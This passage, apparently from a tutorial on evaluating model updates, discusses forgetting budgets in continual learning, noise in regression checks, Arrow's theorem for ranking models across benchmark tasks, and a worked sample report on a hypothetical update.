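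Kang and colleagues tried four budgets on a sequence of text tasks, with 80 saved cases for each earlier task. The results, in percent, are in the order of training:

| Budget b | MuSiQue | ProofWriter | GSM8K | HotpotQA | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 73.3 | 84.3 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 77.5 | 92.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 2.0 |
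| No limit | 28.3 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 3.5 |

Forgetting rose steadily as the budget grew. Average accuracy was highest with a budget of one, but that lead comes from GSM8K alone. Averaged over the other three tasks, a budget of three was better (55.1% against 53.8%). Kang and colleagues may still be right to conclude that a little tolerance helped.

Chance may explain part of the disadvantage of a zero budget. By the last task there are 240 saved cases. If 1.3% of scores flip by chance, as in the repeated runs of Kübler and colleagues, and half of those flips are from pass to fail, a harmless new version would fail between one and two saved cases on average. It would pass a zero budget about one time in five and a budget of three more than nine times in ten.

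As Kang and colleagues point out, a zero budget does not guarantee zero forgetting either, because the saved cases are only a sample. If a version loses none of 240 randomly chosen cases, it could still be losing up to about 1.2% of all such cases, at 95% confidence. Using the same saved cases to pick the best of several candidates makes this bound less reliable.

They also compared a zero budget with no limit on three other sequences. Each cell gives average performance, then forgetting:

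| Sequence | Zero budget | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 61.7 / 2.6 | 63.0 / 10.9 |
| Text reasoning, with a newer model | 70.7 / 0.3 | 76.1 / 0.4 |
| Tasks with images | 68.9 / 0.2 | 68.0 / 0.8 |

On text reasoning, the limit lowered the score by more than 5 points and barely reduced forgetting, while on images the limited version was better on both measures.

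On the household tasks, the unlimited version's small lead over the zero-budget version depends on how the task categories are weighted. The published average weights six categories equally. The percentages fit categories of 17 to 31 test episodes, 134 in all. If those sizes are right, both versions succeeded in 81 episodes, and a competing method called MemRL succeeded in 80. The zero-budget version did better at examining, cleaning and cooling objects, and the unlimited version did better at heating them and at tasks with two objects. The paper's text gives the best competitor's average as 55.6%, but its table lists 60.7% for MemRL, so the lead over the best competitor is at most 2.3 points.

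A limit of three newly failed questions would be too strict for X. With 100 saved questions for each old task, X's net losses of 2, 1 and 1 points mean that it now fails at least four questions it used to answer correctly.

### Letting the tasks vote

If points on different tasks are hard to compare, one can use only the order of the models on each task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. This allows them to apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can always produce an overall ranking and meet all these conditions:

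- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, not on which other models take part.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Their example has three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. If a model gets one win for each model it beats on each task, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins and model 3 has 7. They then add a fourth model without changing how any task orders the first three. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has only 16, although model 1 still beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

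Comparing each pair of models by majority vote across the tasks avoids this dependence on other models, but it produces a cycle in the same example. Model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four.

The theorem does not rule out composite scores. A mean of accuracies uses the size of the differences between models as well as their order, and adding a third model cannot change which of two models has the higher mean. Using the mean requires assuming that a point of accuracy on one task is comparable with a point on another.

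Zhang and Hardt calculated how models' mean scores would change if a share of each task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the differences between them. By choosing the shares, they could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, whose tasks rank models very differently, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank them alike. Shrinking the differences on a task is the same as lowering its weight in the mean, here to as little as a hundredth, although Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant. The experiment therefore shows that weights matter more when tasks rank models differently, but this pattern has only been observed and not proved.

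In a reply titled *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show, drawing partly on older theorems, that any one of three patterns is enough for majority voting to give a consistent ranking when the voters are measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer. In one pattern, the models can be lined up so that each measure has a single best model and, on each side of it, models rank lower the further away they are. This result requires an odd number of measures. The three patterns avoid Arrow's conclusion because they rule out some combinations of rankings.

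Gordienko and colleagues tested this on Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a large evaluation suite. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure was 81%. Where no consistent ranking exists, they recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it.

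A consistent ranking can still be a bad basis for choosing which version to release. If we compare the three versions by majority vote over tasks A to D, Y beats both others by three tasks to one, and the old model beats X by three to one. X comes last because it lost a point or two on three tasks, and its 40-point gain on D counts as a single vote. With only two versions, majority voting can't produce a cycle, but it still ignores the size of each change.

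### A specimen report for update X

A report on X could look like this. The accuracies are the same as before, and the counts of lost and gained answers are invented. The team tested the old model and X on the same 1,000 fresh questions per task, without examples or other help. Before the test, the team chose the weights and decided that accuracy on any old task could drop by at most 5 points.

| Task | Old model (%) | X (%) | Answers lost | Answers gained | Change (points) | Range for the change |
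|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 55 | 35 | −2 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 45 | 35 | −1 | −3.2 to +1.2 |
| C | 70 | 69 | 40 | 30 | −1 | −3.1 to +1.1 |
| D (new) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 420 | +40 | +35.8 to +44.2 |

The ranges include a Bonferroni correction, so there is at least a 95% chance that all four contain the true change. No old task has a clearly established loss, and the ranges exclude a loss of more than 5 points on any of them, so X stays within the limit.

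| Score | Weights for A, B, C, D | Old model | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score, from the cost of errors | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 64.0 |
| Equal weights, for comparison | 0.25 each | 65.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

X improves the main score by 2.9 points, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.9. It scores higher than the old model as long as D has more than 3% of the weight and the other tasks keep their relative weights. Y has the higher mean when all tasks have equal weight, but the team rejected it because accuracy on C fell from 70% to 40%. The tests did not cover refusals of harmful requests, results for separate groups of users, or any ability outside the four tasks.
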